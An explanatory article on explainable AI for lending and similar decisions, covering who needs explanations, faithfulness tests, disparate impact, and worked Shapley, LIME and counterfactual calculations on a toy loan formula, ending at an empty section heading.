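# What makes model explanations meaningful to developers, regulators and affected people, and what they do for accountability for bias

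## What is a model explanation, and who needs one?

A model explanation is information meant to help a person understand why a model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Banks, employers and public agencies use models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, and many of those models are too complicated for anyone to understand directly. The research field that tries to make them understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. It partly revives work from the 1980s, when researchers studied explanations for expert systems, an earlier generation of decision-making programs. Interest then faded for decades.

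Here, a model is a procedure that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and returns a result (the output). Usually a computer has worked out the procedure from records of past cases. For a loan application, the output is approval or refusal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the output from the process behind it, meaning the design, data, workflow and documentation. An explanation can concern either the output or the process.

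### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio + 0.25 × months at current address

Income is in thousands per year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes on debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more and refuses everyone else. One applicant earns 40 thousand a year, has a debt ratio of 35 per cent and has lived at the same address for 12 months. Income adds 20 points to the starting 40, debts take off 14, and the year at the address adds 3, which makes 49, so the lender refuses the application.

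This is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its own rules or weights serve as the explanation. Phillips and colleagues list decision trees and regression formulas among the common kinds. The weights on their own give a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. For example, another thousand of income adds half a point for every applicant. Combined with one applicant's figures, the weights give a local explanation, which accounts for a single decision.

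The fraud-detection system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which screens about 4.2 million transactions a day, combines 250 decision trees over 87 inputs, too many for anyone to follow by eye. A model too complex to read directly needs a post hoc explanation, one computed after the fact. Often separate software produces it by feeding the model chosen inputs and recording the outputs, without access to its internals. The explanation may list the inputs that moved the score or state what would have had to differ for the applicant to succeed. Because it is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does.

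People disagree about whether lenders need complicated models at all. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a record of a discussion in Singapore among officials, companies and academics, reports the common view that readable models tend to be less accurate. Phillips and colleagues cite an opposing view from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that in many cases a readable model is just as accurate, and that for high-stakes decisions one should avoid an unreadable model unless one can prove that no readable model matches its accuracy. A lender can settle the question for itself only by comparing both kinds of model on its own data. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that even a readable model can be understood mainly by people who know some machine learning.

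### Three readers of one refusal

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 100 publications to find out who wants explanations and why. They sort these people into five classes: developers, who build a system; deployers, who decide to use it; users, such as a loan officer who sees the system's score; affected parties, such as the loan applicant; and regulators. They found that most of the publications only assert that explanations help these people achieve their aims, while a minority tested it.

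The developer of the loan formula wants to know whether it should have given the refused applicant a score of 49. Someone may have entered the time at the address in years instead of months. The weight of a quarter of a point per month may also reflect an accident of the training records rather than a pattern that will hold next year. One case is seldom enough to check this, so the developer needs the weights, the training records, the error rates and many other cases, including approved ones.

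A regulator cares less about this applicant than about the lender's policy. The regulator wants to know whether the lender applies the formula to everyone, whether refusals fall more heavily on one group, and how the lender justifies any such difference. The regulator also wants to know who chose 60 as the pass mark, and on what evidence. For the fraud system, according to *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, regulators and compliance officers want tamper-evident records that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocked payment long afterwards. The fraud analysts who use the same system want readable reasons that help them override it quickly and correctly, and the system has 200 milliseconds to produce both the score and the explanation.

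The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, whether the refusal was fair and what to do next. Chen's report imagines a woman called Alice who supplies everything the bank asks for and gets back a bare rejection. She cannot improve her chances, because she does not know what counted against her. If the cause was a bias that the system picked up from its training data, nobody finds out, and the bias goes on working against the next applicant. (What the law obliges a lender to tell her is a separate matter.)

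One document cannot do all of this. A letter that truthfully names the applicant's debts and short residence contains nothing about anybody else, so a regulator could read ten thousand such letters and still not know whether the lender refuses women more often than men. The developer's file holds the comparisons, but it also holds other people's records and the lender's trade secrets, and most applicants could not find their own answer in it. Full disclosure can also make a test less reliable. Langer and colleagues give the example of a job candidate who asks why a selection test produced a low score, where the explanation may teach later candidates to game the test.

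The goals of explainable AI also differ between groups. *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman for Brookings, compares lists of goals published by an engineering body, a US military research programme and the Royal Society. Only the engineering body's list stressed control over the system, while the Royal Society's, written for policymakers, was the only one to include the agency of the people affected.

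### What "meaningful" can mean

The NIST report offers four principles for a system that somebody intends, or the law requires, to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system comes with evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
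- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principle called Explanation sets no standard of quality, so even a false and unreadable explanation would satisfy it. The knowledge-limits principle is easy to overlook, and the loan formula breaks it badly. Someone who has lived in the same house for fifty years gets 150 points for that alone, which is enough for approval at any debt ratio up to 325 per cent, however small their income. The lender should not act on that result, even though the arithmetic is clear.

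NIST uses "meaningful" narrowly, to describe an explanation its audience can understand. In arguments about loans and jobs, the word usually means more than that, and it helps to separate three requirements: the explanation must accurately reflect the model, its audience must understand it, and they must be able to use it for the purpose at hand.

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the decision is wrong. Suppose the lender's clerk typed 35 per cent for the debt ratio when the real figure was 5. The correct score is 61, and the applicant should have the loan. An explanation that gives a debt ratio of 35 per cent as the reason for refusal describes the model's working exactly, so the applicant can spot the mistake. A letter that gave the applicant's occupation as the reason would be just as easy to read but false, because the formula does not use occupation.

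It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true to the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine tests that researchers already use. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation cites and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. If either of two facts is enough for a model to produce a refusal, an explanation that cites only one of them passes the first test but fails the second, because the other fact still produces the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. A vendor's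 assurance that its explanations are faithful is therefore incomplete until the vendor names the test and gives a reason for choosing it.

Whether people understand an explanation depends on who they are. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes one finding to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends with no training, leaving out more each time. Accuracy and accessibility conflict here, since the detail that makes an explanation complete may lose the reader. The inputs need explaining too. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that people want to understand the data behind a prediction as well as the model's behaviour. For example, an applicant who thinks "debt ratio" means total debts divided by savings will misread a letter that explains the decision correctly. Asking people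 whether they have understood is unreliable, because they can be confident and mistaken. Langer and colleagues recommend testing them with tasks instead, such as giving them a new applicant's details and asking them to predict the model's output.

An explanation can be true and plain and still be of no use. An applicant who is told "You have lived at your address for only 12 months" can do nothing about it except wait. The explanation is even less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Górski describes some consumers who receive too little information, such as being told only that an AI system was involved, and others who receive too much, such as formulas and weights with no account of how these relate to their own situation. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically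 meets the recipient's need.

### How people explain things to one another

Much of what researchers believe about the audience for explanations comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argued that people who build models had been relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, when their expertise leaves them badly placed to judge what a lay person can use. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and draws four findings from the survey.

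People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the thing that did not happen the foil, and the right answer depends on it. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour with the same income and debt ratio who has lived next door for 60 months, scores 61 and gets the loan. Anyone with the formula would explain the different decisions by how long each has lived at their address. But if the comparison is with an approved applicant who differs only in having no debts, the right answer is the debts. Anyone who writes a letter giving "the reason" for a refusal has therefore chosen a foil, knowingly or not.

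People also expect explanations to be selective. Almost nobody wants every cause of an event; they want one or two, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to know already, much as in a conversation. Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and a statistical generalisation leaves them dissatisfied unless the explainer also says what causes it.

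These findings describe everyday explanation between people. They fit the applicant much better than the regulator, who has good reason to want the causes that a tactful explainer would leave out. Choosing which reasons to give also gives the explainer power, because a lender that is allowed to name only two reasons out of ten can pick the two least embarrassing ones.

Better wording will not solve the problem raised by the finding about probabilities, because a model derived from past records consists of statistical generalisations. People who moved recently may repay less often, but the formula does not give the reason or make it fair to hold a recent move against anyone. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish between describing and justifying. Explanation methods can show that an input has a large weight. Training gave it that weight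 because doing so produced accurate results, and justifying its use requires going back to the people who chose the data and accepted the result. Górski argues on similar grounds that a refused borrower needs a legal justification as well as any technical explanation.

### When the complaint is discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The law firm Steptoe's summary of the US credit rules also mentions colour, national origin, religion, marital status, age and income from public assistance. None of these appears in the loan formula. A proxy is an input that correlates with a protected characteristic but isn't one itself. If young people and recent immigrants move house more often than others, months at current address is a proxy for age and national origin, and the formula takes points from both groups without using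 either trait as an input.

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when the lender deducts five points from women's scores or chooses the address input because it screens out immigrants. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A lender that adopted the address input in good faith could be responsible for disparate impact if the input shut out immigrants at a far higher rate than other applicants and did little to predict repayment. European Union law has close counterparts in direct and indirect discrimination.

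The status of disparate impact in US credit law is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal credit rules, has issued a rule asserting that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). On 29 October, two organisations sued to stop the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund. Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

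### Trust and appropriate reliance

Deployers often want explanations because they hope explanations will make people trust the system. Trust is an attitude, but the applicant is affected by what the loan officer does. Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. In the case of the mistyped debt ratio, an officer who accepts the score of 49 is over-relying on the model, and an explanation that made the officer more confident in that score would have done harm.

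Langer and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little keep intervening when it works, while people who trust it too much stop questioning it when it doesn't. The aim is to match trust to how good the system is, which sometimes means lowering trust. McDermid and colleagues warn that an explanation presented as more rigorous or complete than it is will create unearned trust. An explanation had the opposite effect in England in 2020, when pupils learned that an algorithm had used their schools' past results to set their exam grades, which favoured rich schools. The rule was simple enough to understand, and Newman recalls that the pupils took to the streets, so the explanation would count as a failure if success were measured by trust.

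### Accountability

Langer and colleagues assign regulators the aim of accountability, a word people use loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also fits a lender and its regulator.

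Explaining is part of the first of three stages of accountability, in which the actor informs the forum. The forum then questions the actor and passes judgment. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because a body can publish everything it knows without facing scrutiny from anyone in particular. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, though some scholars consider reporting and debate enough. Without that possibility, he thinks, the actor is just volunteering information. The consequences need not be fines, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in getting people redress.

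A model explanation covers less than even the opening stage requires, because that stage concerns what people did. The formula shows that each month at an address is worth a quarter of a point. It doesn't show who proposed that input, whether anyone checked its effect on immigrants, or why the lender kept it. McDermid and colleagues therefore place explanation methods within a wider arrangement in which people answer for the decisions they made while building the system. Langer and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing whether a system is fair from making it fair. An explanation can help a regulator judge whether the formula is fair, but the formula will change only if someone at the lender chooses to change it or a forum can make them do so.

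## How is an explanation of one decision computed?

The refused applicant scored 49, which is 11 points below the pass mark of 60. A feature attribution divides the gap between that score and a comparison score among the inputs. A list of ranked reasons names the inputs with the largest shares but leaves out the numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different applicant whom the lender would have approved. The loan formula is simple enough to work out all three by hand, and doing so shows the choices someone has to make. Software for larger models involves the same choices, which are often set by default.

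### Attribution needs a comparison point

Suppose an applicant's income adds 20 points to their score. That doesn't show whether income helped or hurt, because everyone with an income gets some points for it. To find out, we have to compare the applicant with a baseline, which can be another real applicant or a typical one.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a rule for formulas that add up weighted inputs, assuming the inputs are independent of one another. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The lender's average applicant earns 50 thousand, has a debt ratio of 30 per cent, has lived at the same address for 48 months and scores 65. The refused applicant earns 10 thousand less, at half a point per thousand, so income contributes −5. A debt ratio 5 percentage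 points above average contributes −2, and 36 fewer months at the address contribute −9. The contributions add up to −16, the difference between the average score of 65 and the refused applicant's 49.

The same person can also be compared with someone who only just passes, earning 44 thousand, with a debt ratio of 20 per cent and 24 months at the address.

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Applicant who just passes | Attribution |
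|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −5 | 44 | −2 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 35 | 30 | −2 | 20 | −6 |
| Months at address | 12 | 48 | −9 | 24 | −3 |
| Score | 49 | 65 | −16 | 60 | −11 |

The main reason for the low score depends on whom the applicant is compared with, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. If the comparison is with the average applicant, time at the address is the main reason and debt is the least important. If it is with an applicant who just passes, debt is the main reason.

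Both sets of numbers are correct, but they explain different things. The comparison with the average applicant explains why this score is lower than usual, and the comparison with the marginal applicant explains why it missed the pass mark. The baseline plays the same role in these calculations as the foil does in Miller's account of explanation.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an input's contribution. If the lender's refused applicants have an average debt ratio of 45 per cent, this applicant's debts count as +4, in the applicant's favour, when compared with theirs. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a similar case, in which an input looks protective against rejection when the baseline is the whole training set, and calls the choice of baseline data "arbitrary". *Do not explain without context* (2021) explains one credit applicant's score against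 three baselines (all applicants, those who repaid and those who defaulted), and the importance of the inputs changes with the baseline.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters, using simulated credit records. They trained a model made of many decision trees, set it to refuse the riskiest 20 per cent, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees grouped them most often with that applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refusals. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When the researchers replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had written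 the simulation, the leading reason changed for 7 per cent of applicants.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a recent, serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The 50 random passing applicants were also using 53 per cent on average, so in that comparison credit use explained almost nothing and the late payment ranked first. The 50 similar passing applicants all had late payments too but were using only 27 per cent, so credit use ranked first. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the shift was the largest of its kind, so most shifts are smaller. Still, a lender that decides to compare people with "applicants who just pass" has to choose which of those applicants to use as the baseline.

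### What this means for a list of reasons

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice giving the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a particular method for picking them, but its official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ones. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. If the marginal applicant in the table represents the people at the pass mark, these two methods correspond to the table's two columns of attributions.

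A lender whose letter has room for two reasons would therefore list "debt ratio and time at address" under one approved method and "time at address and income" under the other. An applicant who gets the second letter isn't told that their debt ratio is the largest part of the gap between them and a successful applicant.

So the word "principal" has no definite meaning until the lender has chosen a baseline. A careful lender would choose one baseline for all its applicants, and record the choice and why it made it before generating any letters. A lender that leaves the choice open can compute both lists and send whichever is less awkward. For instance, if it gives only one reason, it can leave time at address, a possible proxy for national origin, out of this applicant's letter without writing anything false. A regulator who reads the letters cannot detect this without knowing the baseline.

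Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline for these notices should sit close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with an approved applicant. One of the two official methods already works this way. The notice is also supposed to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with a very strong applicant would make that less clear. Shanklin and colleagues' test case is the procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at Wells Fargo. The procedure allows a baseline near the line, but the paper's worked example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The argument for a baseline near the line is convincing for a letter to an applicant, and it would put debt first here. A developer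 looking for odd applications may still prefer the average.

Whichever baseline is used, the list doesn't show the applicant what to change to get approved. If they respond to the −9 for time at address by waiting until they match the average of 48 months, their score rises to 58 and the lender refuses them again.

### Why Shapley values average over orders

The sums so far were easy because each input contributed separately. Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes off 4 points when the debt ratio exceeds 30 per cent and the applicant has been at the address for under 24 months. The refused applicant meets both conditions and drops to 45. The average applicant meets neither and still scores 65. The attribution has to account for the 4 points, but it isn't obvious whether they belong to debt or to the address.

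One way to find out is to start from the average applicant and swap in the refused applicant's values one at a time. If the debt ratio changes first, the score falls by 2 points, because the penalty doesn't apply to someone with 48 months at an address. Changing the time at address then lowers the score by 13 points, 9 for the address itself and 4 for the penalty. If the time at address changes first, the score falls by 9 points, and changing the debt ratio then lowers it by 6. This method attributes the whole penalty to whichever of the two values changes second.

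Nothing about the application makes one order right. Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, average each input's effect over every possible order. Three inputs can change in six orders, and debt comes after address in three of them, so debt and address each get 2 points of the penalty. This gives −5 for income, −4 for debt and −11 for address, which add up to the 20-point gap between 65 and 45.

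The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum is over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The second bracket is the effect of changing input i after the inputs in S have changed. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before input i. In it, 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

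For the debt ratio there are four such sets. Nothing has changed yet in a third of the orders, only income in a sixth, only address in a sixth, and both in a third. Changing the debt ratio lowers the score by 2 points in the half of the orders where the address has not yet changed and by 6 points in the other half, so the average reduction is 4 points.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score by adding up shares, only averaging over orders, which gives the Shapley values, meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. An input that is absent must get no share. And if someone changes the model so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not shrink. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, and it has become one of the standard tools. Their proof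 takes the baseline as given, so it can't be used to choose between −9 for address and −6 for debt.

The number of versions of the applicant to be scored doubles with each added input, since each input can have either the applicant's value or the baseline's. Three inputs need 8 versions, and the fraud-detection system with 87 inputs would need more than 10²⁶. Software therefore samples some of the combinations or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Some combinations also describe applicants who couldn't exist. A credit file lists a card's limit, its balance and the percentage in use, and swapping just one of these makes the record inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by swapping all three together, but then the attribution can't show which of the three to name in a letter.

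Splitting a joint effect between two factors can also leave both out of the notice an applicant receives. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 units of risk, though neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

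Ranking inputs by what changing each one alone would achieve does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so that ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open, but ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking for notices to explain why an input's share of a joint effect should determine whether people are told about it.

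The lender now drops the penalty, and the applicant's score returns to 49.

### LIME, a local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a different way to compute an attribution, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one prediction by fitting a readable model to the region around that prediction. The software creates many slight variations on the applicant, perhaps one with an income of 38 thousand and another with 15 months at the address, and runs each through the real model. It then fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting the variations closest to the applicant most heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

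For the loan model, a plain version of LIME would recover the lender's weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.25, because the model is a simple weighted formula. Income has the largest weight, although it did not rank first with either baseline. But if the lender recorded time at the address in years instead of months, its weight would be 3 and it would rank first. Comparing LIME weights directly with Shapley values makes little sense, because LIME weights measure how fast the score changes, while Shapley values measure how many points separate two applicants.

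For a complicated model, the explanation also depends on how much the variations differ from the applicant and how quickly their weight falls as that difference grows. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME sets these by rule of thumb, and derived the only weighting with which the same fitting procedure produces Shapley values. Because the variations are random, the explanation also depends partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in how LIME explanations are fitted and warns users not to overlook them.

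Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated common explanation methods from 1 to 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They gave LIME a 1 and SHAP a 4 for stability, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. They gave LIME a 2 and exact SHAP values a 5 for naming only inputs that influenced the result. These ratings are judgements drawn from the literature, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then changed every one.

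### Choosing one counterfactual among many

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without dividing points among the inputs. The applicant needs 11 more points. An income of 62 thousand instead of 40 thousand would add them, as would a debt ratio of 7.5 per cent instead of 35 per cent, or 44 more months at the address. Many combinations would also work, such as 10 thousand more income with a debt ratio 15 percentage points lower. All of these explanations are true, but a letter has room for only one or two.

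Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change that works, borrowing the philosophers' idea of the closest possible world. Training a model means adjusting its weights to fit the data. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant instead, searching for the made-up applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

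where f(x′) is the made-up applicant's score, y′ is the score wanted (here 60), and d is the distance between the made-up applicant and the real one, x. The first part penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the facts. The software raises λ, the importance of hitting the target, until the score is close enough.

Which change the letter reports then depends on how the lender measures distance. If the lender adds up the raw changes, 22 thousand of income is the smallest, compared with 27.5 points of debt ratio and 44 months at the address, so the letter is about income. If time at the address is recorded in years, the 44 months become 3.7 and the letter is about the address. Wachter and colleagues remove this dependence on units by dividing each change by the input's typical spread among applicants, measured as the median distance from the median. If that spread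 is 10 thousand for income, 8 points for debt ratio and 30 months for time at the address, the three changes come to 2.2, 3.4 and 1.5, and the address change is the smallest whatever the units.

Another common measure squares the changes before adding them up, which favours many small changes over one large one. On the raw figures, the explanation for this applicant would combine earning 11.6 thousand more, cutting the debt ratio by 9.3 points and staying 5.8 months longer. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add unsquared changes because the resulting explanation usually alters only one or two inputs, which makes it easier to read.

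Their own experiment shows that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce an impossible answer. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the closest values that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared, unscaled distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in them counted as small. When they divided each change by the variable's typical spread and did not square it, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

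Wachter and colleagues think the closest counterfactual is not always the best one to give, so they suggest offering several different ones and considering which facts can change at all. Their search treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. The applicant might well find a job paying 62 thousand in another city, but moving there would reset the time at address to zero, and the score would reach only 57. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because a reliable account of what causes what is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person.

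They also point out that errors in a file often do occur one at a time, which makes counterfactuals good for catching them. In the earlier example, a clerk typed a debt ratio of 35 per cent instead of 5. An applicant who is told "You would have been approved at 7.5 per cent or below" can see that the entry is wrong and that the error decided the case.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. They minded if the methods picked different top inputs, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.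 They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 inputs instead of 7. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about simple formulas. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered.

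Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners and researchers conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either chose by arbitrary habit, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Newer results on how well SHAP and LIME agree are mixed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares them on a credit-risk model with 17 inputs. Their top-ten lists share eight inputs, but two lists chosen at random would share about six. The two methods also rank the inputs quite differently, with home ownership first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. Agreement was much closer for a cloud-security system in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), where LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three inputs in 91.4 per cent of 500 cases. But the paper also describes its main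 SHAP tool as incompatible with the model that made those 500 decisions, so it is unclear what LIME was compared with.

Two methods can disagree without either having failed, just as −9 for address and −6 for debt don't prove an arithmetical mistake. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are right, since they can share a baseline or an assumption that doesn't suit the case. A lender whose tools conflict should check whether it used them to answer the same question before asking which is more accurate.

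### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin has another reason besides accuracy for preferring readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats a post hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first, and argues that it "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the original everywhere, the lender could use it instead. If it matches nine times out of ten, one explanation in ten is false, and the reader can't tell which. Even a good imitation can use different inputs from the original. For example, a second model might predict the lender's refusals quite well from people's occupations, because occupation is correlated with income, even though the loan formula never uses occupation.

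Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team improved the predictions much more by correcting faults in the data, which they found because they could read the results. Rudin also reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, over half the forms will contain an error. Rudin accepts that some field may need an unreadable model but had not come across one.

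Many researchers start from the opposite view of accuracy. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often outperform simple ones, and Lundberg and Lee write that large datasets have increased this advantage. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that combinations of decision trees appeal to lenders partly because they let the effect of heavy credit use depend on someone's payment history and the age of their file. A readable model can also include a few rules of this kind. The 4-point penalty took one sentence to state, and a formula with three such rules would still be readable, but one with three hundred would not.

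A year before Rudin's paper, Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation can be useful without conveying a model's inner workings. The objection that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to their counterfactuals, because a counterfactual makes one statement about the model rather than imitating it. Anyone with access can check that statement by running the model on an income of 62 thousand. Shanklin and colleagues likewise test an explanation's faithfulness only against the limited claim it makes. An attribution of −9 to the address can be exactly right about the gap to the average applicant while leaving out everything else.

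Rudin's objection therefore applies most strongly to imitations such as LIME. But when an explanation is true but partial, the lender can still choose which part to tell, even if the model is readable. The loan formula is as readable as models get, and it still yields two different main reasons for one refusal, depending on the baseline. However, an applicant or regulator who has the formula can redo the sum with the other baseline.

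## What do developers learn from explanations?

The developer of the loan model can find mistakes in the data by comparing attributions across thousands of cases. Suppose one branch enters time at address in years instead of months, so that someone who has lived in the same place for 48 months appears in the file with a 4. Time at address then contributes −11 to that person's score, relative to the average applicant, when it should contribute 0. One such figure could reflect a recent move, but if it appears throughout a branch's files, the cause is probably a data error.

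Other mistakes don't show up in an attribution. Suppose the software fills in the average, 48 months, whenever time at address is missing. The refused applicant's neighbour, with the same income and debts and 60 months at the address, should score 61 and get the loan. If the 60 is missing, the neighbour scores 58 and the lender refuses. The attributions are −5 for income, −2 for debts and 0 for the address, because the filled-in value is also the baseline. They describe the model correctly, but the input that caused the refusal gets a zero. Counting how many people in the file are listed with exactly 48 months at their address would quickly reveal the problem.

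### What companies use them for

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of these struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and one wondered whether 5 features would work as well as 60. Several wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the training data, and one organisation wanted to know whether the drifting features mattered much to the model. In financial firms, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before release. Data scientists there hoped explanations would help them show that a model was sound, for example by checking that a small change in an input did not change the output much.

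The other interviewees described what their organisations already did. One company helped lenders with credit-risk models. Before launch, the lenders' risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to check that the model used the same inputs a person would. Analysts can catch a model that relies on something absurd this way, but they will miss one that reflects their own mistaken assumptions.

Another company analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that count most towards the output, and saw that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People who raise their cheeks are usually smiling, so this had worked well enough in training. Explanation succeeded here as a debugging tool, though the engineers knew which part of the face the model should use. They could study only a few videos this way, because averaging heatmaps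 over 100 million frames produced nothing meaningful.

### Whether explanations reach anyone else

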